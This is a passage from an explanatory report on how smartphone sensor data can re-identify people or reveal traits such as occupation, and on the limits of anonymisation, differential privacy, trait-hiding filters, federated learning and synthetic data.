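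Kounadi and Resch describe how someone can be identified in research data that contains no names. Researchers publish sensor measurements with the sex and occupation of the person who supplied each one, but without names or codes. They also report that every participant supplied 100 measurements. An outsider filters the file for men in a certain job and gets exactly 100 rows, so they all come from one man. If only one man in the area has that job, the outsider knows who he is and can read everything the sensors recorded about him.

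This example assumes that the occupation is correct, and a classifier's guess is much less useful. Suppose the 120 people in the district are in a phone file that doesn't list occupations, and an outsider uses a classifier that detects nurses as accurately as the South Asian one detects unemployment. It would flag about 36 of the 120 phones, and one time in three it would miss the nurse the outsider was looking for. The outsider could combine the flag with other clues, but couldn't safely rule out anyone who wasn't flagged.

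Even without a name, a workplace address helps identify a phone's owner because it usually points to an employer and a short list of jobs. Many hospitals, schools and law firms publish staff pages with names and photographs, and people list their employers on LinkedIn. If an analyst knows that a phone spends its days at a small veterinary practice and its nights on a particular street, the practice's website and a telephone directory may be enough to identify the owner. An analyst can also start with a known person and look for their phone, as The Pillar's reporters did with a priest.

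### How realistic is re-identification?

A file without names often covers only a small part of the population, so a record that matches someone may belong to someone else. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds one record with an employee's birth date, sex and ZIP code. The insurer could reply that one of the other 99,000 customers might have the same details, so the employer can't be sure the record is the employee's. Some companies and statisticians argue that this doubt protects people.

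To measure the doubt, Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates how common each combination of details is, even from a small sample. If p is the probability that a random person has the combination and n is the size of the population, then

chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)^(n − 1)

chance that a match is right = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n × p)

For Weld, the model puts the chance that he was unique at 58% and the chance that Sweeney had found the right record at 77%. The second figure is higher because an outsider who has to choose between two matching people will still be right half the time. If the record had also listed his five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

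The model was fairly reliable when Rocher and colleagues tested it on census and survey data. Trained on only 1% of the population, it was wrong about 7% of the time when it gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique. An incomplete file therefore protects people with common details but not those with unusual ones, and an outsider can often tell who is unprotected. The tests used tables of demographic details, though, not sensor logs.

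People also object that outsiders rarely know the right facts, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to match a few sightings to a record. *Expanding the attack surface* (Tournier and de Montjoye, 2022) used phone records in which people had about 51 location points in an average week, so at most about 30% of the 168 hours in a typical record contain a point. If a neighbour sees someone at four random times, the chance that the record covers all four is below 1%. A search that requires all four to match will usually discard the right person.

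Tournier and de Montjoye show that an outsider can identify someone without having records from the same period. They built a profile of when and where each of 500,000 people used their phones over ten weeks, then compared one person's records from the following five weeks with these profiles. The most similar profile belonged to that person 79% of the time, and each further week between the two periods lowered this by about 0.9 percentage points. Their program also estimated the probability that each match was correct, and about 5% of the matches it rated above 95% were wrong.

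Companies could have enough other data about a person to find them in records without names, but a neighbour would have much less. Five weeks of records contain about 250 points per person, far more than anyone would learn from social media or chance meetings. A data broker could have that many from another app, and an employer could get them from a company phone. Someone who knows only a few facts would have to rely on where the person lives and works, the two places that appear repeatedly in most records.

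Another objection is that many published attacks concern badly protected data. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) examined 14 attacks and found that only two involved data that met existing standards. Only one of those two was on health data, and it correctly identified just 0.013% of the records. Some later cases also involved poor protection. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how New York's taxi data exposed drivers because taxi numbers were poorly disguised, and how people could then follow celebrities' journeys by comparing the data with paparazzi photographs.

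A better disguise for the taxi numbers would have prevented that attack, but the journeys would still have been in the data. In 2016 journalists identified politicians in a file of three million Germans' browsing histories, which had no names but included details of health and sexual preferences. The phone records in the unicity studies had no names or numbers either. El Emam's review is good evidence that careful protection of hospital tables can work. It is weaker evidence about movement logs, where the useful information and the identifying information are largely the same.

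### From small experiments to whole populations

Most identification experiments involve hundreds or thousands of people, while a broker's file can cover millions. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) forecast how accuracy falls as the crowd grows. They start from groups of people whom the outsider can't tell apart. Someone in a group of four has a 25% chance of being picked correctly, so each group contributes one correct pick on average, whatever its size:

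share identified correctly = number of groups / number of people

If the known facts divide 1,000 people into 400 groups whose members look identical, an outsider who guesses within the matching group will pick the right person 40% of the time on average. If the crowd grows to 10,000, most of the added people will match an existing group, so the success rate will fall. How fast it falls depends mainly on how much information the facts contain and how many people have rare combinations of them. Rocher and colleagues estimate both from small experiments. For example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a crowd of 100 and 80% in a crowd of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a crowd of 10,000.

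They applied this to four methods.

| Clue | People or devices in the original data | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of direct phone contacts | 43,000 | Falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people |
| Writing style | 500 | Falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people |
| Browser settings | 5.5 million | 75% of 4 billion devices |
| Photograph of a face | 1 million | 62% of 7.5 billion people |

The forecasts for crowds of billions are uncertain. When the researchers predicted accuracy in crowds ten times larger than those they had measured, the typical error was 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of method. For crowds a thousand times larger, it was 23 to 33 points. The forecast for faces is for a crowd more than seven thousand times larger than the one measured.

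The difference between methods is more dependable and helps in judging phone data. Location traces still single people out in very large crowds. Contact patterns identify people much better within a company or university than across a country. The researchers count app use among the clues that nobody has shown to work at scale, and experiments with a few dozen people can't show whether gait and typing do. Rocher and colleagues point out that a low average risk doesn't make everyone safe, because people with unusual habits may be easy to find even when most others aren't.

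Even after a search has narrowed to a few candidates, someone has to turn an address and a workplace into a name. This used to take hours of reading, so an outsider needed a reason to investigate a particular person. Language models greatly reduce the work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave language-model agents the text of pseudonymous online profiles and let them search the web, and the agents identified many of the people behind the profiles. Text is an easier starting point than a sensor log because people mention their jobs, towns and hobbies in it. But a log with coordinates can reveal a home street, an employer and a weekly swimming session, and an agent could check those against public pages for thousands of phones with little effort.

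## How can a trait be disclosed when nobody is re-identified?

Someone can learn a person's job from a file of phone records without finding out which record belongs to that person. In an invented example, researchers logged the phones of nine people in one town for a month and want to publish the results without names.

| Age | District | Steps per working hour | Noise (decibels) | Nights away from home | Occupation |
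|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | Harbour | 900 | 68 | 9 | Soldier |
| 20s | Hill | 850 | 71 | 11 | Soldier |
| 20s | Station | 940 | 66 | 8 | Soldier |
| 30s | Harbour | 620 | 58 | 5 | Nurse |
| 30s | Hill | 560 | 62 | 6 | Paramedic |
| 30s | Station | 590 | 57 | 7 | Midwife |
| 40s | Harbour | 140 | 47 | 0 | Programmer |
| 40s | Hill | 110 | 45 | 1 | Accountant |
| 40s | Station | 170 | 49 | 0 | Lawyer |

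Suppose that neighbours know who took part, how old they are and where they live, but not what their phones recorded. Each combination of age and district occurs only once, so a neighbour could use them to find a participant's row.

### k-anonymity

Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, proposed a rule to prevent this. The publisher lists the details that outsiders could also find elsewhere, here age and district. Sweeney calls these the quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of these details in it appears in at least k rows. If the researchers delete the district column, the table becomes 3-anonymous, because each age group has three rows. Someone looking for a 27-year-old neighbour can't tell which of the three rows is the neighbour's. But all three rows belong to soldiers, so the neighbour must be a soldier.

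*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, calls this a homogeneity attack and estimates how often it would work. Suppose a table has 60,000 people in groups of five, and a sensitive trait takes three equally common values that are unrelated to the other details. The chance that all five people in a group share the same value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. That exposes the trait for about 148 of the 12,000 groups, or 740 people. Occupation would probably be exposed for more people, because people of similar age in the same district often do similar work, especially near a barracks or a university.

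Sweeney's example of a 2-anonymous table has the same weakness. It lists 11 patients, including two Black women born in 1965 who both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a woman with those details is in the table learns that she has hypertension. The table does protect people's identities, which was Sweeney's stated aim.

The attack works only if the outsider knows that the person is in the file. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that nobody can learn a trait beyond doubt unless the data cover a whole population, because otherwise the person might not be in the data. That doubt gives some protection in a large city, but less among colleagues who joined a study together. A landlord or an advertiser also may not need to be certain of the trait.

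### l-diversity

Machanavajjhala and colleagues' remedy, l-diversity, requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive trait. One way to measure this is entropy, which is high when a group's members are spread evenly over many values:

−Σ p log p ≥ log l

Here p is the share of the group with each job. The group of three soldiers has an entropy of 0, so it fails for any l above 1. The group of people in their thirties has three different jobs and an entropy of log 3, so it is 3-diverse. To learn which job someone in this group has, a neighbour must rule out the other two. In general, an outsider needs l − 1 facts that each rule out a job, and the publisher doesn't have to guess which facts the outsider might know.

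The jobs in that group are nurse, paramedic and midwife, so the neighbour learns that the person works in health care. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian call this a similarity attack in *t-Closeness* (2007). They tested it on US census data for 30,162 people, with occupation as the sensitive column. They divided the 14 occupations into three families of similar jobs and generated 21 tables that met the entropy rule for l = 2. In 13 of them, at least one group contained only jobs from one family. One table revealed the job family of 916 people, about 3%.

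l-diversity also ignores how common a trait is. In Li and colleagues' example, 1% of people test positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is 2-diverse, but anyone known to be in it now has a 50% chance of being positive. A group with 49 positive results and one negative is exactly as diverse as one with 49 negative results and one positive.

### t-closeness

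Li and colleagues proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of values in every group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. The distance measures how much of the group's mix would have to move to other values, and how far, to match the whole table.

Suppose that moving a share of a group to another job in the same field counts as 0.5, and moving it to a different field counts as 1. In the whole table, soldiers make up a third of the people and each of the other six jobs a ninth. To match the table, two thirds of the soldiers' group would have to move to other fields, so its distance from the table is 0.67. The group of three health workers is also at a distance of 0.67, although it is 3-diverse.

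The researchers can do better by publishing the district and deleting the age. The Harbour group then has a soldier, a nurse and a programmer. To match the whole table, two ninths of the group's distribution must move from nurse to the other health jobs and two ninths from programmer to the other office jobs, with each move weighted by half. The distance is 4/9 × 1/2, or 0.22. Someone with a neighbour in Harbour learns that the neighbour has a one-in-three chance of being a soldier, the same chance as for any participant.

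This protection works only if the table's overall mix of jobs is harmless to reveal. If all nine people were soldiers, every group would match the table, and neighbours would still learn everyone's job. Li and colleagues accept this limit because publishing any version of the table reveals the overall mix. They also admit that t is hard to interpret. With their measure, a rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 40% to 50% both count as 0.1, though the first makes the trait eleven times as likely.

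Two tables can together reveal a trait that neither reveals alone. If one table shows that a person is a soldier, a nurse or a programmer, and another shows that the same person is a soldier, a midwife or a lawyer, the person must be a soldier. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) tested this kind of attack on census data and found considerable breaches even with l-diversity and t-closeness. Another weakness is that anonymising programs often remove no more detail than they must. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) proves that, for some kinds of data, this lets an outsider recover part of what was removed.

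### Restoring a column that isn't there

The researchers could delete the occupation column, or never ask about jobs in the first place. The other columns would still allow someone to infer occupation in four steps:

1. A company recruits volunteers in another town, logs their phones and asks what they do for a living.
2. It trains a classifier on their data. The classifier might learn that people who take fewer than 300 steps per working hour have office jobs. Among the rest, those who spend more than seven nights a month away from home are soldiers, and the others work in health care.
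3. It downloads the nine rows, which have no occupation column.
4. It runs the classifier on each row and gets a guess for each person.

This rule would put all nine people in the right field, but only because the example is easy. A classifier like WorkR would make far more mistakes on real strangers.

Making the sensor columns k-anonymous may not help. Anonymising programs usually group people with similar data and average their values, because this loses the least detail. The three soldiers would each get the same 897 steps, 68 decibels and 9.3 nights away, and the classifier would still label all three as soldiers. Averaging over people with different jobs would protect them better, but it would also make the data much less useful.

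The company can also skip the third step. It can run the classifier on a phone still in use and attach the guess to the phone's advertising ID, without knowing the owner's name. Khaokaew and colleagues designed WorkR to make a separate guess for each 15-minute slot, so a 40-hour week would give 160 guesses. Choosing the most common guess would remove some random errors, but not those caused by a habit, such as leaving the phone in a locker.

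With a large language model, the company can do without the volunteers too. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that infers people's traits from their public posts. They argue that this kind of risk comes from what the models can do, not from sensitive training data, so existing data privacy frameworks may not suit it. Ninghui Li, a co-author of the paper, also helped develop t-closeness.

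### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, trace the idea to work that began in 2002 with databases such as a census in mind. A program M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every set of results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. The publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0, the data have no effect on the results, so they are useless. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely.

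Randomised response is the simplest example. Suppose an app developer wants to know how many users have a second job. Each phone tosses a virtual coin in secret. If it lands heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Users with a second job therefore send "yes" 75% of the time, and users without one 25%. Each answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

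The developer can still work out the total:

share of "yes" answers = ¼ + ½ × true share

If 2,800 of 10,000 phones send "yes", the estimated share of workers with a second job is 2 × (0.28 − 0.25), or 6%, which will usually be within two percentage points of the truth. If an employer intercepts one worker's "yes", the probability that this worker has a second job rises only from 6% to about 16%, because a "yes" triples the odds.

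The strength of the protection depends on ε. If ε were 10, an answer could multiply the odds that a person has the trait by about 22,000, so one "yes" would make the trait almost certain. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) calls the guarantee meaningless for large ε.

Even with a small ε, differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning about people like the participants. If the survey finds that 40% of night porters have a second job, a hotel can estimate a 40% chance that its own night porter has one, even if that porter never used the app. Differential privacy allows this by design, because the purpose of the survey is to learn about groups such as night porters.

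### Is a statistical inference a privacy breach?

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that inferring a person's trait from a statistical pattern doesn't in itself violate their privacy. For example, medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr S, aged 40, smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. They argue that the studies didn't violate his privacy, since researchers discovered the link before he was born, and that calling this a breach would make science itself a privacy attack.

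Bun and colleagues were replying to critics of the US Census Bureau's plan to use differential privacy. The critics had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the protected census data as with the older data, and the critics concluded that the protection might not work for everyone. Bun and colleagues saw the same result as a success because the protected data kept a general pattern without exposing anyone's census form.

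Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made a similar distinction in a 2016 blog post. pennmkse, a University of Pennsylvania account, summarised it on Twitter as "your secrets" versus "secrets about you". If a nurse reports her job to a study and the study leaks it, the leak exposes her secret. If a model trained on other nurses' data infers her job, the inference exposes a secret about her, and protecting the training data could not have prevented that.

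Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much an outsider gains from having a trained model. Imputation means filling in missing values from patterns in the rest of the data. In one experiment, the outsider knew everything about 10,000 Texas patients except their ethnicity, and had complete records from some other patients. In half of the tests, the outsider could also inspect the inner workings of a model trained on the 10,000 patients and others. The outsider then picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, from a group in which about 28% were.

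| Other patients' records | Correct without the model | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% |

An outsider with 5,000 records gained little from the model, because they could find the same patterns without it. An outsider with only 50 records did no better than chance without the model, and the model doubled their success rate. Differential privacy made little difference. When Jayaraman and Evans trained the model with ε = 1, the outsider with 50 records still picked correctly 41 to 52% of the time, depending on the version of the attack.

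They conclude that the model was revealing general patterns, not individual records. If those patterns are already public, releasing the model adds no risk, but often they aren't. They add that, for someone harmed by an inference, it doesn't matter whether it came from a general pattern or an individual record. They also cite Graham Cormode's *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) for the view that a model creates a privacy risk if it allows better guesses about someone, whether or not that person's data helped to train it.

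That view is close to an older definition of disclosure, which dates back to the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977. In the version that Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024) quote in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, a disclosure has occurred if a release lets someone determine a person's record more accurately than they could without it. Dwork showed that no useful release can always avoid this. If someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, publishing that average reveals Gross's height, although she isn't in the data.

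If 98% of construction workers are men, you learn nothing about an individual construction worker by guessing that they are male, however often you are right. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, therefore compare each guess with the best one that someone could make from the same data without that person's record. They also revisit a 2014 study that used a warfarin-dosing model to guess patients' genetic details. The guesses were 22% more precise than always choosing the most common value, but only 3% more precise than guesses made the same way for patients outside the training data.

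For occupation, this measure covers only part of the risk. The volunteers' privacy loss is roughly the difference between the model's accuracy on them and its accuracy on people outside its training data. Differential privacy can narrow that gap, but it isn't designed to lower the model's accuracy on strangers, which an advertiser or employer would rely on.

Bun and colleagues are right that people in a well-protected study have little reason to object. But their example assumes that someone already knows Mr S smokes. With a phone, the equivalent fact is a month of data on the owner's movements, noise levels and nights away. Training a classifier with differential privacy doesn't limit who may collect that data or run the classifier on it. Learning what nurses' days look like can be ordinary science, but labelling one nurse's phone also requires her data, and she can reasonably object to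 that use.

### Why refusing to take part doesn't help

Refusing to join a study keeps a person's answers out of the data, but a model trained on everyone else can still infer them. Jayaraman and Evans found that, in one test with differential privacy, the outsider's picks were right 49% of the time for patients in the training data and 48% for patients outside it. In another test, without differential privacy, they removed the 39 or so patients whom the attack had exposed most and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 other patients became exposed. They write that someone in this position has "no hope" of preventing the inference by withholding their data.

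Differential privacy guarantees that leaving out one person's data can't change a model's behaviour by more than a small factor. This reassures people who are deciding whether to volunteer, but it also means that they can't protect themselves by refusing.

Withholding a phone's log would protect its owner better, because a classifier needs some data about the person it labels. This is hard to do completely, since apps can read motion data without asking permission and other people's phones can detect a nearby device by Bluetooth.

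A company can train a classifier to recognise nurses using labelled data from only some of them, and it can pay those nurses to take part, as the project behind WorkR paid its volunteers. They can agree to the use of their own data, but not on behalf of the others whom the model later labels. The whole profession could in principle prevent this labelling by refusing to provide data, because an ordinary classifier would then have no examples of nurses to learn from.

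## Which technical measures reduce the risk, and at what cost?

A company can only make inferences from data it receives, so the simplest protection is to send less data. Other measures alter the data, keep them on the phone or restrict who can use them. Several of these measures work better against re-identification than against attribute disclosure.

### Collecting less, and more coarsely

Apps could read the motion sensors less often. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization*, lowered the sampling rate of phone recordings made at 50 readings a second. Activity recognition remained almost as accurate at rates above 20 readings a second. But even at five readings a second, a neural network could tell the 24 participants apart with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 4% for guessing.

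Very low sampling rates damage some uses more than others. At one reading a second, a model in *A Study on Hyperparameters Configurations for an Efficient Human Activity Recognition System* (2023) failed completely to recognise one person's Nordic walking, while the rate made no difference to recognising when someone was lying down. Slow sampling doesn't reliably prevent tracking. The program in *PinMe* (2018) worked out a car's route from phone sensors almost as well with one reading every ten seconds as with faster sampling. It failed only when readings were more than 50 seconds apart, at which point it could no longer detect the car turning.

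Totals over longer periods protect identity better. Na and colleagues could match hardly anyone from daily activity totals alone. *Privacy Concerns Regarding Occupant Tracking in Smart Buildings* (2020), a study of sensors that measure footsteps through the floor, found that averaging over longer periods also made gender harder to infer. The drawback is that a daily total can't show when someone was active or what they were doing.

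Coarse data can still reveal a person's job. WorkR used noise levels instead of sound, a count of places instead of coordinates, and app categories instead of app names, and it still predicted occupations well for people whose data it had trained on. Replacing coordinates with place categories removes home addresses from the data, but "fire station" reveals a firefighter's job as clearly as coordinates do, so a category has to cover many kinds of workplace to hide the job.

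Leaving out a whole group of features has a larger effect. WorkR's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points when Khaokaew and colleagues left out the physical features. An app that left them out couldn't count steps. Collecting fewer kinds of data helps little if the remaining kinds are rich, like the photos, contacts and calendars in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*.

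### Processing on the phone

A fitness app doesn't need raw motion data to show someone's daily steps. The phone can count them and send one number instead of about five million acceleration readings. Anyone who later buys or steals the app's database will find little in it that identifies a person or suggests a job. The drawback is that the company can't use old recordings to correct a fault in its step counter.

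Processing data on the phone protects the owner only if the uploaded result is harmless. An app that infers the owner's job and uploads the answer has disclosed the trait, even if the raw data never leave the phone. Owners also have to trust the app, since an update could make it start uploading all the raw data.

If a company needs more than a total, the phone can send only selected features. In *DYSAN*, Boutet, Frindel and colleagues (2020) tested a method that removes the features most closely linked to gender. Removing them made gender much harder to infer, but accuracy in recognising four activities fell to 32%.

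### Filters trained to hide a trait

Boutet and colleagues developed DySan, which alters motion data before an app receives them. In tests, they used it to hide gender while keeping activities such as walking and jogging recognisable.

DySan consists of three neural networks. The filter takes 2.5 seconds of accelerometer and gyroscope readings and produces an altered version in the same format. The attacker tries to guess the person's gender from the altered version, and the third network tries to recognise the activity. Training adjusts the filter to minimise

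J = α (½ − g) + λa + βd

and adjusts the attacker to minimise g. Here g is the attacker's error rate, averaged over men and women, a is the error rate for activities, and d measures how much the filter has changed the readings. The weights α, λ and β add up to 1. The two objectives conflict because anything that lowers g raises J.

Suppose α is 0.5, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.1. With unaltered data, the attacker is wrong 2% of the time and the activity network 5%, so J = 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. A filter that raises these errors to 42% and 10%, with d at 0.2, lowers J to 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.10. This filter therefore scores better in training, although it makes activities harder to recognise. The target for g is ½ rather than 1 because an attacker who was always wrong could reverse every guess.

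The program first trains the filter while the other two networks stay fixed, then trains those two while the filter stays fixed, and repeats this until neither side improves much.

Boutet and colleagues trained 36 filters with different weights, and DySan keeps switching to the one that best suits the current data. They used multiple filters because, with only one, gender could still be inferred with 80% confidence for 60% of the people in a 58-person dataset.

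With DySan, accuracy in guessing gender fell from about 98% to 61% in the 24-person dataset used to train its filters, and to 57% in the 58-person dataset, whose members were not in the training data. Accuracy in recognising activities was between 78% and 92%, depending on the classifier, compared with about 97% on raw data. Activity accuracy was 75% in a more realistic test on the 24 people, where the phone estimated the activity itself before choosing a filter. Accuracy fell most for less common activities, and only half of the windows labelled as jogging were jogging. The step count was 6.5% too high. Running all 36 filters took a mid-range phone about two-thirds of a second for each 2.5-second window and used 1% more battery per hour.

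### Does a new attacker recover the trait?

A filter like DySan is trained to defeat a particular attacker, but a company can train a new one. The company could take recordings from people whose gender it knows, run them through the filter, and train a classifier on the output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters this way in *PASS*, using the same 24-person dataset. The table shows three of them and the researchers' own method, also called PASS.

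| Data | Gender, original attacker | Gender, new attacker | Identity, new attacker | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | – | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.8% |
| BDQ | 64.5% | 79.9% | 31.9% | 92.9% |
| MaSS | 57.5% | 83.7% | 48.4% | 94.6% |
| MSDA | 57.0% | 83.8% | 45.6% | 94.2% |
| PASS | – | 57.0% | 4.6% | 96.8% |
| Always guessing the commonest | 57.0% | 57.0% | 5.3% | 46.6% |

The new attackers recovered much of what the filters seemed to have hidden. MSDA, from Malekzadeh and colleagues' 2018 paper, appeared to reduce gender inference to guesswork, yet a new classifier identified gender correctly 83.8% of the time. The filter had changed the clues to gender so that the first attacker missed them, but it hadn't removed them. Chen and colleagues didn't test DySan, but Boutet and colleagues describe MSDA as the method most similar to it, so DySan's low scores may also depend on the choice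 of attacker.

PASS is trained without an attacker. It replaces each stretch of motion with a real recording from a pool of 4,096. A neural network sets the probability of each replacement so that the activity usually matches while gender and identity are close to random. A new attacker did no better than always guessing the most common class, even when trained on twice as much data as PASS. The drawback is that the app receives someone else's movements, which show that the owner was walking but not whether the owner has started to limp.

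Another recent filter, *CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025), also withstood attackers retrained on its output. It turns random noise step by step into a new recording, guiding it towards the same activity and away from the person's real gender. Two retrained attackers guessed gender correctly 54% and 57% of the time, compared with about 93% on raw data. The activity could still be recognised with 97.2% accuracy, almost the same as before. The filter also hid traits it had not been set to hide. When it concealed gender in another dataset, accuracy in guessing which of three weight groups a person belonged to fell from 92% to 42%.

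These results are encouraging, but the inventors of both methods chose the attackers used to test them. In both tests on the 24-person dataset, the filters and the attackers were also trained on recordings from the same people they were tested on. This makes the attack easier, which strengthens the evidence for the filters, but the tests don't show how well the filters would hide the gender of someone whose walk is unlike that of any of the 24.

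Other researchers have tried to make filters practical. *CFD-HAR* (Gn, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the owner choose which of four traits to hide. Hiding height, weight, age and gender together reduced the score for identifying people from 0.79 to 0.11, and the score for recognizing activities from 0.94 to 0.77. The results look noisy, since people were easier to identify when weight and gender were hidden (0.31) than when only gender was hidden (0.24).

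Most filters have to wait for a complete window of data. *Privacy on the Fly* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by using past readings to predict what to add to the next ones. The changes are no larger than the natural jitter in readings from a phone fixed to a table. These changes reversed 40% of the correct guesses about gender and about 45% of those about whether a player of a phone game was a child. But the method trains against the model that makes the guesses, which a data broker is unlikely to share.

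### Why a job is harder to hide than gender

None of these studies tried to hide occupation. In their datasets, men and women performed the same few activities, so knowing the activity did not help to infer gender. Boutet and colleagues point out that a list of someone's activities could reveal their gender if men and women spent their time differently. People in different jobs do spend their time differently, so a filter that keeps activities recognisable also leaves evidence of occupation in the data.

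Chen and colleagues derive a limit that applies here. For one useful trait U, one hidden trait S and the altered data X′, it is

I(X′; U) ≤ I(X′; S) + H(U | S)

The left side is how much the altered data reveal about U, in bits. The first term on the right is how much they reveal about S. The second is how uncertain U remains for someone who already knows S.

Suppose half the users are nurses, who walk in 90% of their time slots, and half are programmers, who walk in 10%. Users walk in half of all slots overall, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a user is walking in a given slot. Knowing the user's job reduces that to 0.47 bits. Any filter that hides the job completely must therefore destroy at least 53% of the information about walking. Yang and Ardakanian found a similar conflict when they used CLOAK to preserve weight as well as activity while hiding gender. Accuracy for weight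 fell from 92% to 80%, and gender could still be guessed correctly 59% of the time.

A phone's owner might hide only the most revealing activities. *Dynamic User-controllable Privacy-preserving Few-shot Sensing Framework* (2025) describes a filter that replaces recordings of activities on the owner's blacklist with synthetic recordings of harmless ones. A nurse could blacklist pushing a bed, for example, but her step count and working hours would still distinguish her from a programmer.

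### Noise on locations and totals

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result, works best for totals. Exact totals can expose people. If a report counts 214 phones at a hospital and a corrected version counts 213 after one nurse withdraws, the difference shows where her phone was. To prevent this, a publisher adds random noise to each count, with a typical size of

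k / ε

where k is the number of counts that one person can affect and ε sets the strength of the protection. For one count with ε = 1, the typical error is one phone. If the publisher releases hourly counts for every district over a week, each person appears in up to 168 of them, and the typical error rises to 168. That hardly matters for a city centre with 20,000 phones, but a count of 60 in a village becomes useless. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google added such noise to its public reports on how visits to shops, parks and workplaces had changed.

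Noise protects individual movements much less well, because a trajectory contains many points from the same person. Suppose a phone shifts every reported position by a random distance averaging 400 metres. A single point leaves considerable doubt about which building the owner was in, but the average of the points from 30 nights at home will typically be within about 90 metres of the right address. To protect all 30 points together to the level intended for one, the phone would have to shift each by an average of 12 kilometres, which would make the data useless for studying commuting. The phone could prevent averaging by reporting the same shifted point for home every night, but that repeated point would link the person's records.

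Adding noise to motion data did little to hide traits. Song and colleagues found that differentially private noise reversed 14% of correct guesses about gender and 4% of those about age, far fewer than their own method reversed under the same limit on the size of the changes. Yang and Ardakanian explain that such noise alters private and useful information alike, so adding enough to hide a trait could also ruin activity recognition. Differential privacy is also mainly meant to hide whether someone is in a dataset, whereas an app's data is already linked to the phone's user.

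### Federated learning

Khaokaew and colleagues suggest federated learning as a way to protect privacy in later versions of WorkR. A server sends a model to many phones, each phone improves it using its own logs, and the server combines the results:

new model = Σ (nᵢ / n) × model from phone i

Here nᵢ is the number of training rows on phone i, and n is the total. The logs stay on the phones, so there is no central file for a hacker to copy or an analyst to match to names.

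The updates can still reveal the trait. In a neural network with the usual error measure, the slope for each job's base score is the probability the model gives that job, minus 1 if it is the owner's job. If an untrained model gives all six of WorkR's groups the same probability, a technician's phone sends a slope of −0.83 for technicians and +0.17 for every other group. All the rows on one phone normally carry the same job, so the server can identify the owner's job from the only negative slope. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) cites research on inferring speakers' traits in a federated system that recognises emotions in speech. With secure aggregation, phones add random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server sees only the total from a large group and cannot read individual updates.

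Even with secure aggregation, whoever holds the finished model can use it to infer the occupations of people who never took part in training from their phone logs. It will be about as accurate as a model trained centrally to the same standard. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) uses federated learning for a similar task, inferring people's moods.

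Federated learning could also make WorkR less accurate. The simple averaging described above works for neural networks, but WorkR's best classifier consists of decision trees, and the neural network that Khaokaew and colleagues tried reached only 57.5%. Federated versions of boosted trees exist, but they require the phones to exchange more messages. A better use of the technique may be to train filters without collecting people's private traits in one place. *Blinder* (2022) uses it to protect privacy in sensor data.

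### Synthetic data

The second proposal for WorkR is synthetic data. A program learns the patterns in real logs and generates logs with the same patterns for invented people. Researchers can share these logs without publishing anyone's actual record, which makes re-identification harder.

Synthetic logs do not prevent the inference of jobs. Whatever the generator's settings, the logs are useful for building WorkR only if they preserve the link between movement and occupation, and a company can train a classifier on any logs that preserve it and use that classifier on real phones.

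People with rare traits are also hard to represent in synthetic data. WorkR's data had only three job titles in the service group, including chef. A generator that learned that group closely could produce a "synthetic" chef whose daily patterns nearly match a real volunteer's, while one that smoothed the group out might produce chefs who sit at desks like the other volunteers. Training the generator with differential privacy limits the copying, but it erases the patterns of small groups first.

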